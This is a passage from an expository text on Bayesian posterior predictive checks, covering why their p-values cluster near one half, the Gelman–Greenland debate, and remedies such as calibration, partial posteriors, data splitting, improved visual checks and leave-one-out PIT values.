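Here E(yᵢ | θ) and Var(yᵢ | θ) are the mean and variance that the model gives observation i when the parameter is θ. The computation adds two steps to each posterior draw of θ:

1. Simulate a replicated data set using that θ.
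2. Calculate the discrepancy for the real data and for the replicated data, using the same θ in both.

Suppose three counts are 2, 4 and 12, and the model is Poisson with mean and variance θ. If the first posterior draw is θ = 5.5, the discrepancy for the real data is (3.5² + 1.5² + 6.5²)/5.5, or 10.3. If the replicated counts are 6, 3 and 7, their discrepancy is 1.6, so the real data are further from the model. The analyst repeats this for thousands of draws, and the p-value is the share in which the replicated data are at least as far from the model as the real data.

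Unlike a test quantity, which has a single observed value, a discrepancy has an observed value that changes with θ. In this example, it falls from 10.3 at θ = 5.5 to a minimum of 8.4 at θ = 7.4. Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the replicated discrepancy against the observed one for every draw, because the plot shows how large both are as well as how often one exceeds the other.

### Two answers from the same data

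The minimum discrepancy, measured at the best-fitting θ, is essentially the classical chi-squared statistic. It can lead to a very different conclusion from the discrepancy measured at the posterior draws. Gelman and colleagues consider a linear model with n = 250 observations of known variance and k = 200 coefficients with a flat prior, for which the minimum discrepancy is 80.

If the model is correct, the minimum follows a chi-squared distribution with n − k = 50 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The observed value of 80 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the p-value is about 0.5%.

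Coefficients drawn from the posterior fit the real data less well than the best-fitting ones, which adds about 200 to the discrepancy, with a standard deviation of 20. The real data therefore have a discrepancy of about 280, while the replicated data average 250, with a standard deviation of 22. The gap is still 30, but its standard deviation is now √(20² + 22²), or about 30. The gap is only one standard deviation, so the p-value is about 16%.

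Gelman and colleagues concluded that the model fits less closely than one with so many coefficients should, but that the misfit may not harm practical inferences. An excess of 30 looks large relative to 50 degrees of freedom but small relative to 250 observations.

Passing this check is too reassuring for some purposes. A minimum of 80 instead of 50 suggests that the error variance may be 1.6 times what the model assumes. If so, the model's 95% intervals for the coefficients would cover the true values only about 88% of the time. The discrepancy passes because the draws of θ vary so much, so passing doesn't show that the misfit is harmless.

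*Enhancing the performance of a posterior predictive check* (Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman, 2004) treats the gap as a loss of sensitivity. In the linear model, the variance of the reference distribution for the discrepancy is (n + k)/(n − k) times the variance for the minimum. The ratio is 9 in this example, but it would be only 1.04 with 5 coefficients instead of 200. The paper proposes averaging the difference between the replicated and real discrepancies over values of θ drawn from a posterior based on both data sets. In the linear model, this recovers the classical test. For a model of infant temperament that treated all 93 infants as one group, the averaging lowered the p-value from 0.034 to 0.012.

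*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) identifies the same problem but proposes a simpler remedy, evaluating the real data at the posterior mean. This relies on the posterior mean being close to the true parameter. With 200 coefficients and 250 observations, it would not be close, because the estimates would have fitted the noise. The discrepancy for the real data would be 80, while those for the replicated data would average at least 250, so a poor fit would look suspiciously good.

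### Three p-values for one mortality model

The insurance deaths at ages 35 to 64 show how much the version of the check can matter. The model gave each of the 30 ages its own death rate and put a uniform prior on all increasing, convex curves (those that get steeper with age). As with the brain scan, the number of free parameters was unclear, so Gelman and colleagues simulated the reference distributions. The minimum discrepancy for the real data was 29.3.

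| Version of the check | Mean of the replicated minimum | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum discrepancy, replications from the best-fitting curve | 23.0 | 16% |
| Minimum discrepancy, replications from the posterior | 21.1 | 10% |
| Discrepancy at each posterior draw | not used | 6.3% |

The first two versions differ because the best-fitting curve lies at the edge of what the model allows, with long straight stretches that are barely convex. Data simulated from it often break the constraint by chance, so the model fits them badly. Curves drawn from the posterior lie further inside the limits, so the model fits data simulated from them better, and 29.3 looks more unusual by comparison.

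The third p-value is surprising because, in the linear model, the discrepancy gave the less extreme result. Gelman and colleagues thought the prior might be the cause. The minimum measures the distance from the data to the best curve the model allows, however improbable that curve is under the prior. The discrepancy uses curves from the posterior, so it rises if the prior pulls them away from the data. By their account, a uniform prior on increasing, convex curves favours roughly quadratic ones.

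David Draper, commenting on the paper, doubted that the method could tell a bad prior from a bad model for the data. He preferred to vary the prior and the rest of the model in turn and see how the conclusions changed. Gelman and colleagues also said their idea needed further study, and the difference between 10% and 6.3% is weak evidence for it.

A plot immediately shows that the model fails at the oldest ages, but none of the three p-values does. Draper found the plots much more informative than the p-values, and Gelman and colleagues agreed. At age 63, for example, 6 of about 693 insured people died. Draper fitted a version of the model that required only that death rates never fall with age. It predicts about 14 deaths at age 63, with a probability of about 2% for 6 or fewer.

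But an analyst who picks the oddest of 30 ages after looking at the data should expect a result like this fairly often. If each age had an independent 2% chance of looking this odd, there would be a 45% chance that at least one did. Bruce Hill, another commentator, warned that a statistician free to choose any test quantity can get almost any p-value. Gelman and colleagues saw no need to adjust for using several discrepancies, since each measures a different aspect of the model's fit. That is reasonable if the p-values only describe the fit, but not if the analyst rejects the model because of the smallest one. The low figure at 63 deserves attention mainly because it has a plausible explanation, the company's screening of older customers. Draper also found an odd figure at age 46 but saw no obvious explanation for it.

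When the fit is bad enough, the choice of version makes no difference. In the brain scan, the discrepancy was about 35 standard deviations above what the model implies. Even a discrepancy that large did not identify the cause, and Gelman and colleagues listed several possibilities, including errors in the description of the scanner, counts that varied more than a Poisson model allows, and the division of a continuous image into pixels.

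Gelman warned in 2013 about a different problem, in which the model itself imputed most of the values that a check compares.

### Plotting real and replicated data

Gelman and colleagues advise plotting whenever possible, because a plot can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. The analyst can put the real data next to a few replications, or draw a curve for the real data over the curves for many replications. *Graphical posterior predictive checks using the bayesplot package* (Gabry, 2026) describes R functions that make these plots.

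An analyst can check residuals in the same way, by taking one draw of θ and plotting the residuals of the real data beside those of data simulated with that θ. This is especially useful when a correct model would not give an even scatter. With yes-or-no outcomes, for example, the residuals plotted against the predicted probability always fall on two sloping lines, so the analyst needs the simulated plot to see what a correct model would produce.

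Berkhof and colleagues modeled the stress hormone cortisol in 87 men, assuming that the errors had the same variance all day. To check this assumption, they divided the day into ten intervals and used the spread of the residuals in each interval as a discrepancy. The ordinary check suggested a violation in the second interval but was inconclusive. After they averaged over each man's own intercept and slope, the check clearly showed a violation there and possible violations in three other intervals.

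### Plots that mislead

Most overlays use density curves, which the software draws by placing a small smooth bump on each observation and adding the bumps together. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, show that this works well for smooth, unbounded data but can mislead for other kinds. If the data cannot go below zero, bumps near zero still extend below it. For waiting times with an exponential distribution, the curve at zero is only about half as high as it should be. A value that occurs many times, such as a zero or a code for a missing answer, appears as a rounded hill.

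Säilynoja and colleagues suggest checking the plot as if it were a model. The software calculates the share of the area under the plotted curve that lies to the left of each observation. If the curve represents the data well, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. As a quick check, they also suggest treating any single value that makes up more than 2% of the observations as a warning sign.

They tried this on counts of cockroaches trapped in city apartments. The default density curve gave too much weight to small counts and to impossible values between whole numbers. Starting the curve at zero and using narrower bumps fixed the problem for larger counts but not at zero, because so many apartments had no cockroaches. Their recommendations, in simplified form, are:

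| Data | Plot to avoid | Recommended plot |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous and smooth | None in particular | Density curves |
| Continuous, with limits, jumps or repeated values | Uncorrected density curve | Quantile dot plot |
| Counts, especially with few distinct values or many zeros | Density curve | Rootogram |
| Yes or no | Bar graph, density curve | Calibration plot |
| Several categories | Bar graph | Calibration plot for each category |
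| Ordered categories | Bar graph, density curve | Calibration plot for each cumulative probability |

A quantile dot plot usually summarizes the data with 100 dots, so if three dots fall beyond a limit, about 3% of the data lie there. A rootogram shows how often each count occurs, on a square-root scale that makes rare counts easier to see. On this scale, the gap between 1 and 4 is as large as the gap between 100 and 121. Säilynoja and colleagues draw the predictions as separate points with intervals, because a connecting line would suggest values between the counts.

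The advice against bar graphs follows from the problem with sufficient statistics. For yes-or-no data, a bar graph shows only the proportion of each answer, and a model with a single parameter can match that perfectly. Säilynoja and colleagues fitted two models of whether an apartment had any cockroaches: a single-parameter model and a regression that used information about the apartments. The bar graphs showed no clear difference between the two.

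A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with how often the event happened. Usually the predictions are grouped into bins, and changing the bins can change the plot drastically. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a version that sorts the cases by predicted probability and averages neighbouring outcomes only where the observed rate would otherwise fall. For example, if the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, the rate would fall from the second to the third, so the method averages those two and the estimated rates become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

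In this plot, the one-parameter model gave every apartment the same probability, which was right on average. The regression distinguished between apartments, but its predictions were underconfident for those without cockroaches. A third model, with a separate component for zeros, stayed within the range expected of a well-calibrated model.

These recommendations rest on simulated data, the cockroach counts and long teaching experience, not on an experiment showing that analysts make better decisions with the new plots. The case against bar graphs is still strong, because it follows from what they leave out. In another example, one of two models for ordered categories contained a programming error. Its bar graph looked fine, and only the calibration plots showed that its predictions were underconfident.

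Even a good plot can make a model look better than it is if it shows the same data used to fit the model. Each observation pulls the fitted model towards itself, so it tends to fall too close to the middle of its predictive distribution. For flexible models and small data sets, Säilynoja and colleagues therefore recommend predicting each observation from the others.

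## Why posterior predictive p-values cluster near one half

An observation used to fit a model tends to lie closer to the fitted value than a new observation would. Suppose five measurements come from a normal distribution with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean with a flat prior. The posterior for the mean is centred on the sample average. The difference between each measurement and that average has a variance of 0.8σ², because the measurement makes up a fifth of the average. The difference between a replicated measurement and the average has a variance of 1.2σ², of which σ² is chance variation and 0.2σ² is uncertainty about the mean. The check therefore compares a deviation that is too small with a reference distribution that is too wide.

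Both effects push the p-value towards one half. When the model is right, a check of whether the first measurement is unusually high gives a p-value below 0.05 only 2.2% of the time, compared with 5% for a calibrated p-value. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, blame a "double use" of the data, first to fit the model and then to compute the tail probability.

### How far from uniform

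Meng (1994), in *Posterior Predictive p-Values*, worked out how often small p-values can occur when the model is right. Let q denote the classical p-value computed at a given θ. If we repeatedly draw θ from the prior and then data from the model with that θ, q at the true θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior predictive p-value treats θ as unknown and averages q over the posterior. This averaging keeps the mean at one half but reduces the spread.

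Statisticians describe the distribution of posterior predictive p-values as "less variable than uniform". Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2015) give the exact meaning in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*. For any convex function (one that curves upwards, such as a square), the function's average over the p-values is no larger than its average over a uniform variable. The p-values therefore have a mean of one half and a variance of at most 1/12, the variance of the uniform.

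Meng also proved that the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most 2α. To see why, suppose the p-value is at or below α in a share s of the repetitions. The average of q over those repetitions is then at most α. Because q is uniform, its average over any share s of the repetitions is at least s/2, which is the average over the share with the smallest q. So s/2 is at most α, and s is at most 2α.

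The chance of rejecting a true model at level α is usually below α, but it can reach 2α. In an example from Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, a particle travels a random distance, uniform between 0 and 1, along a straight track that ends in a loop. Suppose the track is 0.9 long and the loop 0.1. The particle is equally likely to go round the loop clockwise or anticlockwise, and the analyst sees where it stops but not which way it went. The discrepancy is the distance travelled. If the particle stops a quarter of the way round, measured clockwise, it has travelled either 0.925 or 0.975. A replicated particle would go further with probability 0.075 or 0.025, so the posterior predictive p-value is the average, 0.05. The p-value is the same wherever on the loop the particle stops. The particle stops on the loop 10% of the time, so a 5% check rejects the true model 10% of the time.

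This happens because different positions are extreme in the two directions, and the data can't show which direction is right. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson think it could also happen in complex models, but they observe that for everyday models the p-values seem to be very conservative, meaning that small values are too rare. There is no general limit on how conservative they can be, because one can construct a check whose p-values are all arbitrarily close to one half.

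A small p-value is therefore still good evidence against the model, but a middling one is much harder to interpret. If the model and its uniform prior were right, a p-value as low as the 0.029 for the switches in the 20 trials would occur at most 5.8% of the time.

### The loss of power

Bayarri and Berger point out that a conservative model check often gives the analyst no warning of an inadequate model, even though statisticians often welcome conservatism in formal testing as a form of caution. In one of their examples, which comes from Meng, the model treats four observations as normal with mean zero and unknown variance, and the test quantity is the absolute value of the sample mean.

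Suppose the observations are 9, 9, 11 and 11. Nobody would think they came from a distribution centred on zero, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.0004. But the posterior predictive p-value is 0.12. The model fixes the mean at zero, so it can only explain values near 10 with a standard deviation of about 10, which puts an average of 10 only two standard errors from zero. Moving the data further from zero never brings the p-value below 0.12, because the estimated standard deviation grows in proportion.

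Dividing the average by the sample standard deviation solves the problem in this example, because the distribution of the ratio does not depend on the unknown variance. Bayarri and Berger warn that a suitable test quantity may be hard to find in more complex models.

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) showed in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* that the posterior predictive p-value stays conservative even in large samples if the average value of the test quantity changes with θ. If the average is the same for every θ, the p-value becomes uniform as the sample grows.

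Their first example is a regression on one predictor, v. The analyst checks it by asking whether the outcomes are also related to a second variable, w. If v and w have a correlation of ρ, the fitted slope on v has already absorbed part of any relationship with w. The observed test quantity then varies around its fitted value with a variance proportional to 1 − ρ², while the reference distribution has a variance proportional to 1 + ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, these are 0.19 and 1.81. Their formulas give the following results for a one-sided 5% check:

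| Correlation of v and w | False-positive rate | Power when the best test has 80% | Calibrated equivalent of a p-value of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 64% | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | About 10⁻¹¹ |

A p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable if v and w are uncorrelated, but it is overwhelming evidence against the model if their correlation is 0.99. Analysts rarely report this correlation. Robins and colleagues compare this to choosing between swimming and skiing after hearing that the temperature is 30 degrees, without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

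The same thing happens with a more ordinary check. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the speed of light, and a textbook by Gelman and others used the smallest of them to check a normal model. Robins and colleagues studied a similar test quantity, the 5th percentile of the data. Their formulas imply that, in large samples, a posterior predictive check of this percentile at the 5% level rejects a true normal model about 0.16% of the time. The check has about 32% power where the best test based on the same quantity would have 80%.

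Plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimate gives a less conservative p-value than averaging over the posterior. The observed data helped to determine the estimate, so they lie closer to the fitted value than new data would. Plug-in predictions are too narrow for new data, but their spread is closer to that of the observed data around the fit. In the regression example, the observed data have a variance around the fit proportional to 1 − ρ², compared with 1 for the plug-in distribution and 1 + ρ² for the posterior predictive distribution. Bayarri and Berger recommended the plug-in p-value over the posterior predictive one, though they preferred two new p-values of their own to both.

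### Two examples from Gelman

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, argued that a p-value stuck near one half is sometimes what an analyst should want. In his first example there is a single observation y, which is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Bayes' rule gives

θ | y ~ N(cy, c), where c = 100²/(100² + 1) = 0.9999

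and a replicated observation adds its own variance of 1:

yʳᵉᵖ | y ~ N(cy, 1 + c)

The test quantity is y itself. The observed value exceeds the centre of the posterior predictive distribution by (1 − c)y, or about y/10,000, and the distribution's standard deviation is about 1.41. The p-value is therefore about Φ(−y/14,000), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

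Suppose y is 500, which is five prior standard deviations from zero. The p-value is Φ(−0.035), or 0.486. To bring it down to 0.025, y would have to be about 28,000.

Gelman compared this with a recalibrated p-value, which he called a u-value. It is the probability of getting a posterior predictive p-value this small if θ is drawn from the prior and y from the model. Here the p-value falls as y rises, so the u-value is the prior predictive probability that y is 500 or more. The prior predictive distribution of y is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the u-value is 3 × 10⁻⁷.

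He preferred 0.486. The posterior for θ is centred on 499.95 with a standard deviation of 1, which is a sensible estimate from one measurement of 500, and the prior has had almost no influence on it. Changing the prior's standard deviation makes this clearer:

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior predictive p-value | Recalibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 499.8 | 0.444 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
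| 100 | 499.95 | 0.486 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 500 | 499.998 | 0.499 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 500.000 | 0.500 | 0.46 |

The conclusion about θ and the posterior predictive p-value are practically the same in every row. The recalibrated value, however, ranges from extremely small to unremarkable because of a choice that hardly affects the posterior. Gelman accepted that the conflict with the prior would matter to someone who needed the probability of the data under the whole model, for example to compare models by Bayes' rule.

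The epidemiologist Sander Greenland drew the opposite lesson from this example in a 2014 email exchange, which Gelman published on his blog. Greenland saw an observation five standard deviations from what the analyst expected as direct evidence that something had gone badly wrong, perhaps because somebody had misrecorded the data by orders of magnitude. Gelman answered that the posterior was fine for future inferences. Greenland replied that this was true only if the model for the data was correct.

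Greenland's objection is strong when there is only one observation. Suppose the true reading was 5.00, but somebody dropped the decimal point and recorded 500. The posterior is then centred on 499.95 instead of near 5, yet the posterior predictive p-value is still 0.486, because with one observation and a vague prior the check has nothing independent to compare the data with. Only the conflict between the reading and the prior could have alerted the analyst, and Gelman's choice of p-value does not measure that conflict. If the analyst picked the prior for convenience, though, the conflict means little, because 500 may be a reasonable reading.

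Gelman's second example counts against his own method. The model treats 1,000 values as independent normal observations with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ, but 990 of them are missing. The test quantity is the skewness of all 1,000. For each posterior draw of θ, the analyst simulates the 990 missing values, adds them to the ten observed ones, and compares the skewness of the completed data set with that of 1,000 replicated values.

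The model can hardly ever fail this check, because it generated 99% of the completed data. Suppose the ten real values have a standard deviation of 1 and a skewness of 2. Fewer than 1% of normal samples of ten would be that skewed. Yet the ten values raise the skewness of the completed data by only about 0.02, while the difference between the completed and replicated skewness varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the p-value is about 0.43.

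Gelman conceded that recalibration would work here. When the model is right, most p-values from this check lie between about 0.45 and 0.55, so a recalibrated value would show that 0.43 is unusual. Checking the skewness of only the ten real values would also work and would be simpler. Gelman and his colleagues had run into the same problem in 2000 with regressions for discrete data. They had based residual plots on continuous values the model had imputed, and the imputed noise hid the misfit. Gelman advised avoiding discrepancies that depend on unknown quantities unless they contain very little imputed information.

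### Two ideas of calibration

In the same paper, Gelman disputed the claim that posterior predictive p-values are uncalibrated. If the models were true and we could collect many cases with a p-value of 0.4, the replicated test quantity would be larger than the observed one in 40% of them. He compared the difference between a p-value and a u-value to that between a posterior interval and a confidence interval, which also need not agree.

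This defence is correct in that 0.486 is the right probability for a second measurement of the same θ. But Greenland thought the defence irrelevant to the critics' complaint, which was about how often the check rejects true and false models. He compared the check to testing a classifier on the data used to build it, which greatly overstates the classifier's accuracy.

Much of the argument has been about the phrase "using the data twice". Gelman argued that the p-value conditions on the data exactly once, as every posterior probability does. Greenland pointed out that y appears on both sides of the bar in P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y). Gelman replied that by this logic y² uses the data twice too. The critics also disagreed about the definition. According to *Rejoinder*, Bayarri and Berger's reply to comments on their 2000 paper, Michael Evans held that only splitting the data into two independent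 parts avoids double use, while Hal Stern took the opposite view. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, which gives the 0.8 and 1.2 in the example of five measurements whatever it is called.

Bayarri and Berger disagree with Gelman about what a check is for. They want a number that has the same meaning in every problem, and a calibrated p-value provides one. An analyst who will discard a model when p falls below 0.05 needs to know how often that rule discards good models and bad ones. Gelman considers all his models false and says he has never needed such a rule in the hundreds of problems he has worked on. He wants to see where the model's predictions differ from the data. He wrote in 2013 that if a false model predicts the data well, "we do not want our test to reject".

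The regression example shows that both positions can be reasonable. Suppose w affects the outcome, and v and w have a correlation of 0.99. As in Tarpey's example, the slope on v is then good for prediction but wrong as an estimate of v's own effect. If the goal is only to predict similar cases, the model should pass the check. But its predictions will fail for new cases in which v is high and w is low. Greenland wrote more generally that an identifiable fault in a model will harm its predictions beyond the data.

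Even an analyst who shares Gelman's aim has reason to worry about the clustering, because a p-value near one half may mean either that the model describes a feature of the data well or that the check could hardly have given any other answer, as with the 990 missing values. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) argues that breaking a posterior predictive check into its parts can provide information for improving the model that the overall p-value hides.

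Critics have proposed several ways to correct the p-value or to avoid fitting and checking a model with the same data. Greenland suggested a simpler compromise of always reporting a recalibrated or prior predictive check alongside the posterior predictive one. Gelman favored looking at several kinds of replication but would not make it a rule, because the right kind depends on how the analyst will use the model. Greenland concluded that they agreed in broad terms but differed on the details.

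## Checks that keep some data back or correct the p-value

Gelman's recalibrated p-value, the u-value, works for any model with a proper prior. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk had proposed it as a general correction in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2005). They treated the posterior predictive p-value as a test statistic and simulated its distribution. After computing the p-value for the real data, the analyst does the following:

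1. Draw θ from the prior and simulate a data set with it.
2. Fit the model to the simulated data and compute the posterior predictive p-value as before.
3. Repeat many times. The calibrated p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose p-value is no higher than the real one.

If the prior and the rest of the model are right, the real data set comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so the calibrated p-value is uniform at any sample size.

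The drawback of this correction is that the model must be refitted to each simulated data set. In one example, Hjort and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets and 2,000 replications of each. If a model takes a minute to fit, 2,000 refits would take about 33 hours.

For some linear regressions, a formula replaces the refits needed to calibrate the p-value. Hjort and colleagues used it on a model that predicted speedskaters' times in the last race of a championship from their times in the first three. The calibrated p-value was 0.135. The ordinary one was 0.444, which looks like an excellent fit, but 90% of ordinary p-values would lie between 0.404 and 0.563 if the model and prior were right.

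Calibration can also reverse the ranking of two models. Two models of survival in a bird, the European dipper, had ordinary p-values of 0.075 and 0.060. The first had twelve parameters, with separate survival and recapture probabilities for each year, and the second had two. After calibration the p-values were 0.002 and 0.022, so the twelve-parameter model looked worse. But the two-parameter model is a special case of it, so with the best parameter values the twelve-parameter model must fit the data at least as well. The calibrated p-value is also a check on the prior, and it was probably low partly because the twelve-parameter model's prior let survival jump to any value between 0 and 1 from one year to the next.

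The choice of prior matters just as much for Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. A textbook checked whether the middle of the data is symmetric, got a p-value of about 0.2, and attributed the asymmetry to chance. The calibrated p-value is 0.067, which is close to surprising, with a prior worth half an observation, and 0.466 with a prior worth 50 observations.

The method also needs a realistic prior to simulate from. The prior in the insurance example implies that nearly everyone dies before 65. Hjort and colleagues suggested keeping such a prior for fitting and using a narrower one for calibration, for instance one that puts the death rate at the oldest age between 3% and 7%. Simulating from the posterior instead would avoid the problem, but in their normal example the resulting values were hardly ever extreme, because the simulation already depended on the real data.

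### A test quantity that needs no correction

Some test quantities give nearly uniform p-values without any correction. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value*, proved this for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted distribution:

T = √n × max over y of | share of observations at or below y − fitted probability of a value at or below y |

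The analyst estimates the parameters again for every replicated data set, so each data set, real or replicated, is compared with a curve fitted to it. For a normal model, the distribution of the test statistic T does not depend on the mean or standard deviation. Shen showed that in large samples this distribution hardly depends on the parameters in a much wider class of models, and the posterior predictive p-value then becomes uniform.

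In simulations with a gamma model, the p-values were close to uniform with as few as 10 observations. In small samples, a badly placed prior produced too many small p-values when the estimate was the posterior mean, but not when it was the maximum likelihood estimate. Maximum likelihood also avoids a Bayesian refit for each replication.

With 100 observations, the check detected data from two other distributions and data with an omitted predictor. A test designed for the omitted predictor was better at finding it but was insensitive to the other two faults. The proof covers only independent observations from a single distribution, so it does not apply to regression.

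### Taking the test quantity out of the fit

Bayarri and Berger's partial predictive p-value keeps all the data but removes from the posterior whatever the test quantity has contributed to it. The analyst divides the likelihood by the probability density of the observed value t:

partial posterior ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(t | θ)

The rest is an ordinary check, with θ drawn from the partial posterior.

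In the earlier example with observations of 9, 9, 11 and 11, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.12 because the values' distance from zero inflated the estimated standard deviation to about 10. The partial predictive check leaves the sample mean out of the posterior, so the estimate depends only on the scatter of the four values around their mean and falls to about 1.2. The p-value is then 0.0004, the same as the t-test's.

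The p-value is uniform in large samples, but the method is not widely used. The density p(t | θ) often has no closed form, and the analyst has to repeat the work for each test quantity. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) also point out in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* that if the test quantity is a sufficient statistic, removing it leaves no information about θ in the data, and the method becomes Box's prior predictive check.

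### Splitting the data

Moran and colleagues proposed a simpler way to avoid the overlap:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Fit the model to the first part.
3. Simulate replications of the second part from that fit.
4. Compare the test quantity or discrepancy in the replications with its value in the real second part.

They proved that the p-value is uniform in large samples if the model is right and the test quantity is approximately normal. The first version of their method lacked this property, and they corrected it after Jiawei Li and Jonathan Huggins pointed out the error.

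Their main example is a ridge regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. They simulated data from a linear model with normal errors, so the regression equation was correct, and varied only the width of the prior on the coefficients. With a narrow prior, both the ordinary check and the holdout check accepted the model. With a wide prior, the estimates were poor, and the holdout check rejected the model while the ordinary check still gave p-values close to one half.

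Fifty observations cannot determine 100 coefficients, and a wide prior lets the undetermined combinations take extreme values. Coefficients drawn from the resulting posterior fit the original observations but predict new ones badly. The ordinary posterior predictive check does not test predictions of new observations. Box's prior predictive check also rejected the wide priors, but only when they were even wider.

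A second example was a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. Moran and colleagues fitted it to 100,000 *New York Times* articles, using half of each test article to estimate that article's mixture and the other half to check the model. The ordinary p-value stayed near one half however many topics they allowed. The holdout check began to reject models with more than 200 topics, but it did not reject models with very few. Held-out data expose overfitting, but a model that is too crude can pass because its predictions are vague, as the models with too few clusters did earlier.

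### Power lost and power hidden

In the ridge regression, Moran and colleagues also tried two recalibrated versions of the ordinary check, and neither rejected the wide priors. Recalibration replaces each p-value with its rank among simulated p-values. If the p-value is the same for good and bad models, its rank can't distinguish them either.

They show this with a normal model of known variance, checked by the sample average, where the posterior predictive p-value is always about one half. This holds even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, so the only variation recalibration can use is simulation noise.

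The holdout check compares the averages of two separate samples. With 100 observations in each and a standard deviation of 1, the averages should differ by about 0.14 under the normal model, but two Cauchy averages typically differ by about 2. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check of the largest value would also detect the problem.

In other cases the p-value does vary, but over a range too narrow to reach 0.05, and recalibration then recovers the power. The regression of Robins and colleagues, in which the analyst checks for an omitted variable w that is correlated with the predictor v, is one. Their large-sample formulas also give the power of a holdout check that uses half the data for fitting and half for checking. These are the figures for a one-sided 5% check where the best test on all the data has 80% power:

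| Correlation of v and w | Ordinary check | Recalibrated | Holdout, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 80% | 14% |

Splitting is clearly the worse remedy here. At zero correlation the ordinary check needs no correction, so splitting only halves the sample. At 0.9 splitting does better than the ordinary check but much worse than recalibration. An analyst who suspects a particular omitted variable would do better to test for it on all the data. A holdout check is worth the smaller sample when the analyst can't tell how closely the test quantity follows the fitted parameters, which is common in large models.

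### Splitting more than once

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently arrived at the same holdout check, which they call the single split check. They found that if the model can match the average value of the test quantity, the check's power levels off below 100% as the amount of data grows.

Suppose the model is normal with a fixed standard deviation, the real standard deviation is twice as large, and the test quantity is the sample average. The averages of the two halves of the data then typically differ by twice as much as the model predicts, so a two-sided 5% check rejects about 33% of the time, whatever the sample size. If the real standard deviation is half the assumed one, the check almost never rejects.

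Li and Huggins's divided check splits the data into folds, runs a single split check inside each fold, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. Differences that are consistently twice or half as large as they should be then show up as a pattern in the p-values. They proved that the check's power tends to 100% as the data grow, and that its false-positive rate stays correct if the number of folds grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. For 5,000 observations, they would use 64 folds of about 78 each.

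One test of these checks used delayed flights from New York in 2013 and modeled how late they were beyond the first 15 minutes. The model was a geometric distribution, which has one parameter and a much lighter tail than the real delays. The test quantity was the reciprocal of the average delay, which the fitted parameter reproduces automatically. The ordinary check never rejected the model. The single split check rejected it about half the time at every sample size from 500 to 5,000, while the power of the divided check quickly rose to 100% as the sample grew.

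### Small, grouped and ordered data

The divided check is a poor choice for small samples. Newcomb's 66 measurements make only seven folds, so each fit uses about five observations. All five of the divided check's p-values lay between 0.2 and 0.6, although the data include a reading of −44 and most readings lie between 16 and 40. The single split check gave a p-value of practically zero for the standard deviation, because only one half of the data contains the −44. The ordinary check gave 0.94.

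Splitting also makes the prior more influential, since each fit has fewer observations to outweigh it. Li and Huggins simulated Poisson data whose true rate lay in the upper tail of the prior. They advise against the single check if the prior supplies 10% or more of the information in a fit, and against the divided check if it supplies 1% or more. A prior worth one observation exceeds the 1% limit in a fold with 39 observations for fitting.

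With grouped data, the analyst must choose between holding back whole groups and holding back some observations from every group. Li and Huggins simulated groups of eight observations. When the group averages had a skewed distribution that the model did not allow for, holding back whole groups worked far better than the ordinary check. When the observations varied too much within groups, the ordinary check worked better than every kind of split.

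A random split of a time series puts neighbouring observations on both sides, so the held-out data are hardly new to the model. Li and Huggins compared random splits with holding back the end of the series. A more elaborate model of the flight delays, a regression on month, weekday and distance, had a p-value of 0.13 in the ordinary check. Holding back observations throughout the year gave 0.63, and holding back the last half gave practically zero. The check found no problem with how the model filled gaps in the year, but the model could not forecast. Which result matters depends on whether the model will be used for forecasting.

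### One observation at a time

Leave-one-out checking holds back one observation at a time, so each fit uses almost all the data. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model gives to a value no higher than the one observed. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of at most 12 mm of rain and exactly 12 mm falls, the PIT value is 0.3. When forecasts are right, one observation in ten falls below its forecast's 10% point, one in five below the 20% point, and so on, so the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

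For a leave-one-out PIT value, the prediction for each observation comes from a model fitted to all the others. Doing this directly takes one fit per observation, but software usually fits the model once and reweights the posterior draws to approximate leaving out each observation.

In the earlier example of five normal measurements, the deviations from the average had a variance of 0.8σ², while the predictive variance was 1.2σ². When each measurement is predicted from the average of the other four, both variances are 1.25σ², and each PIT value is exactly uniform.

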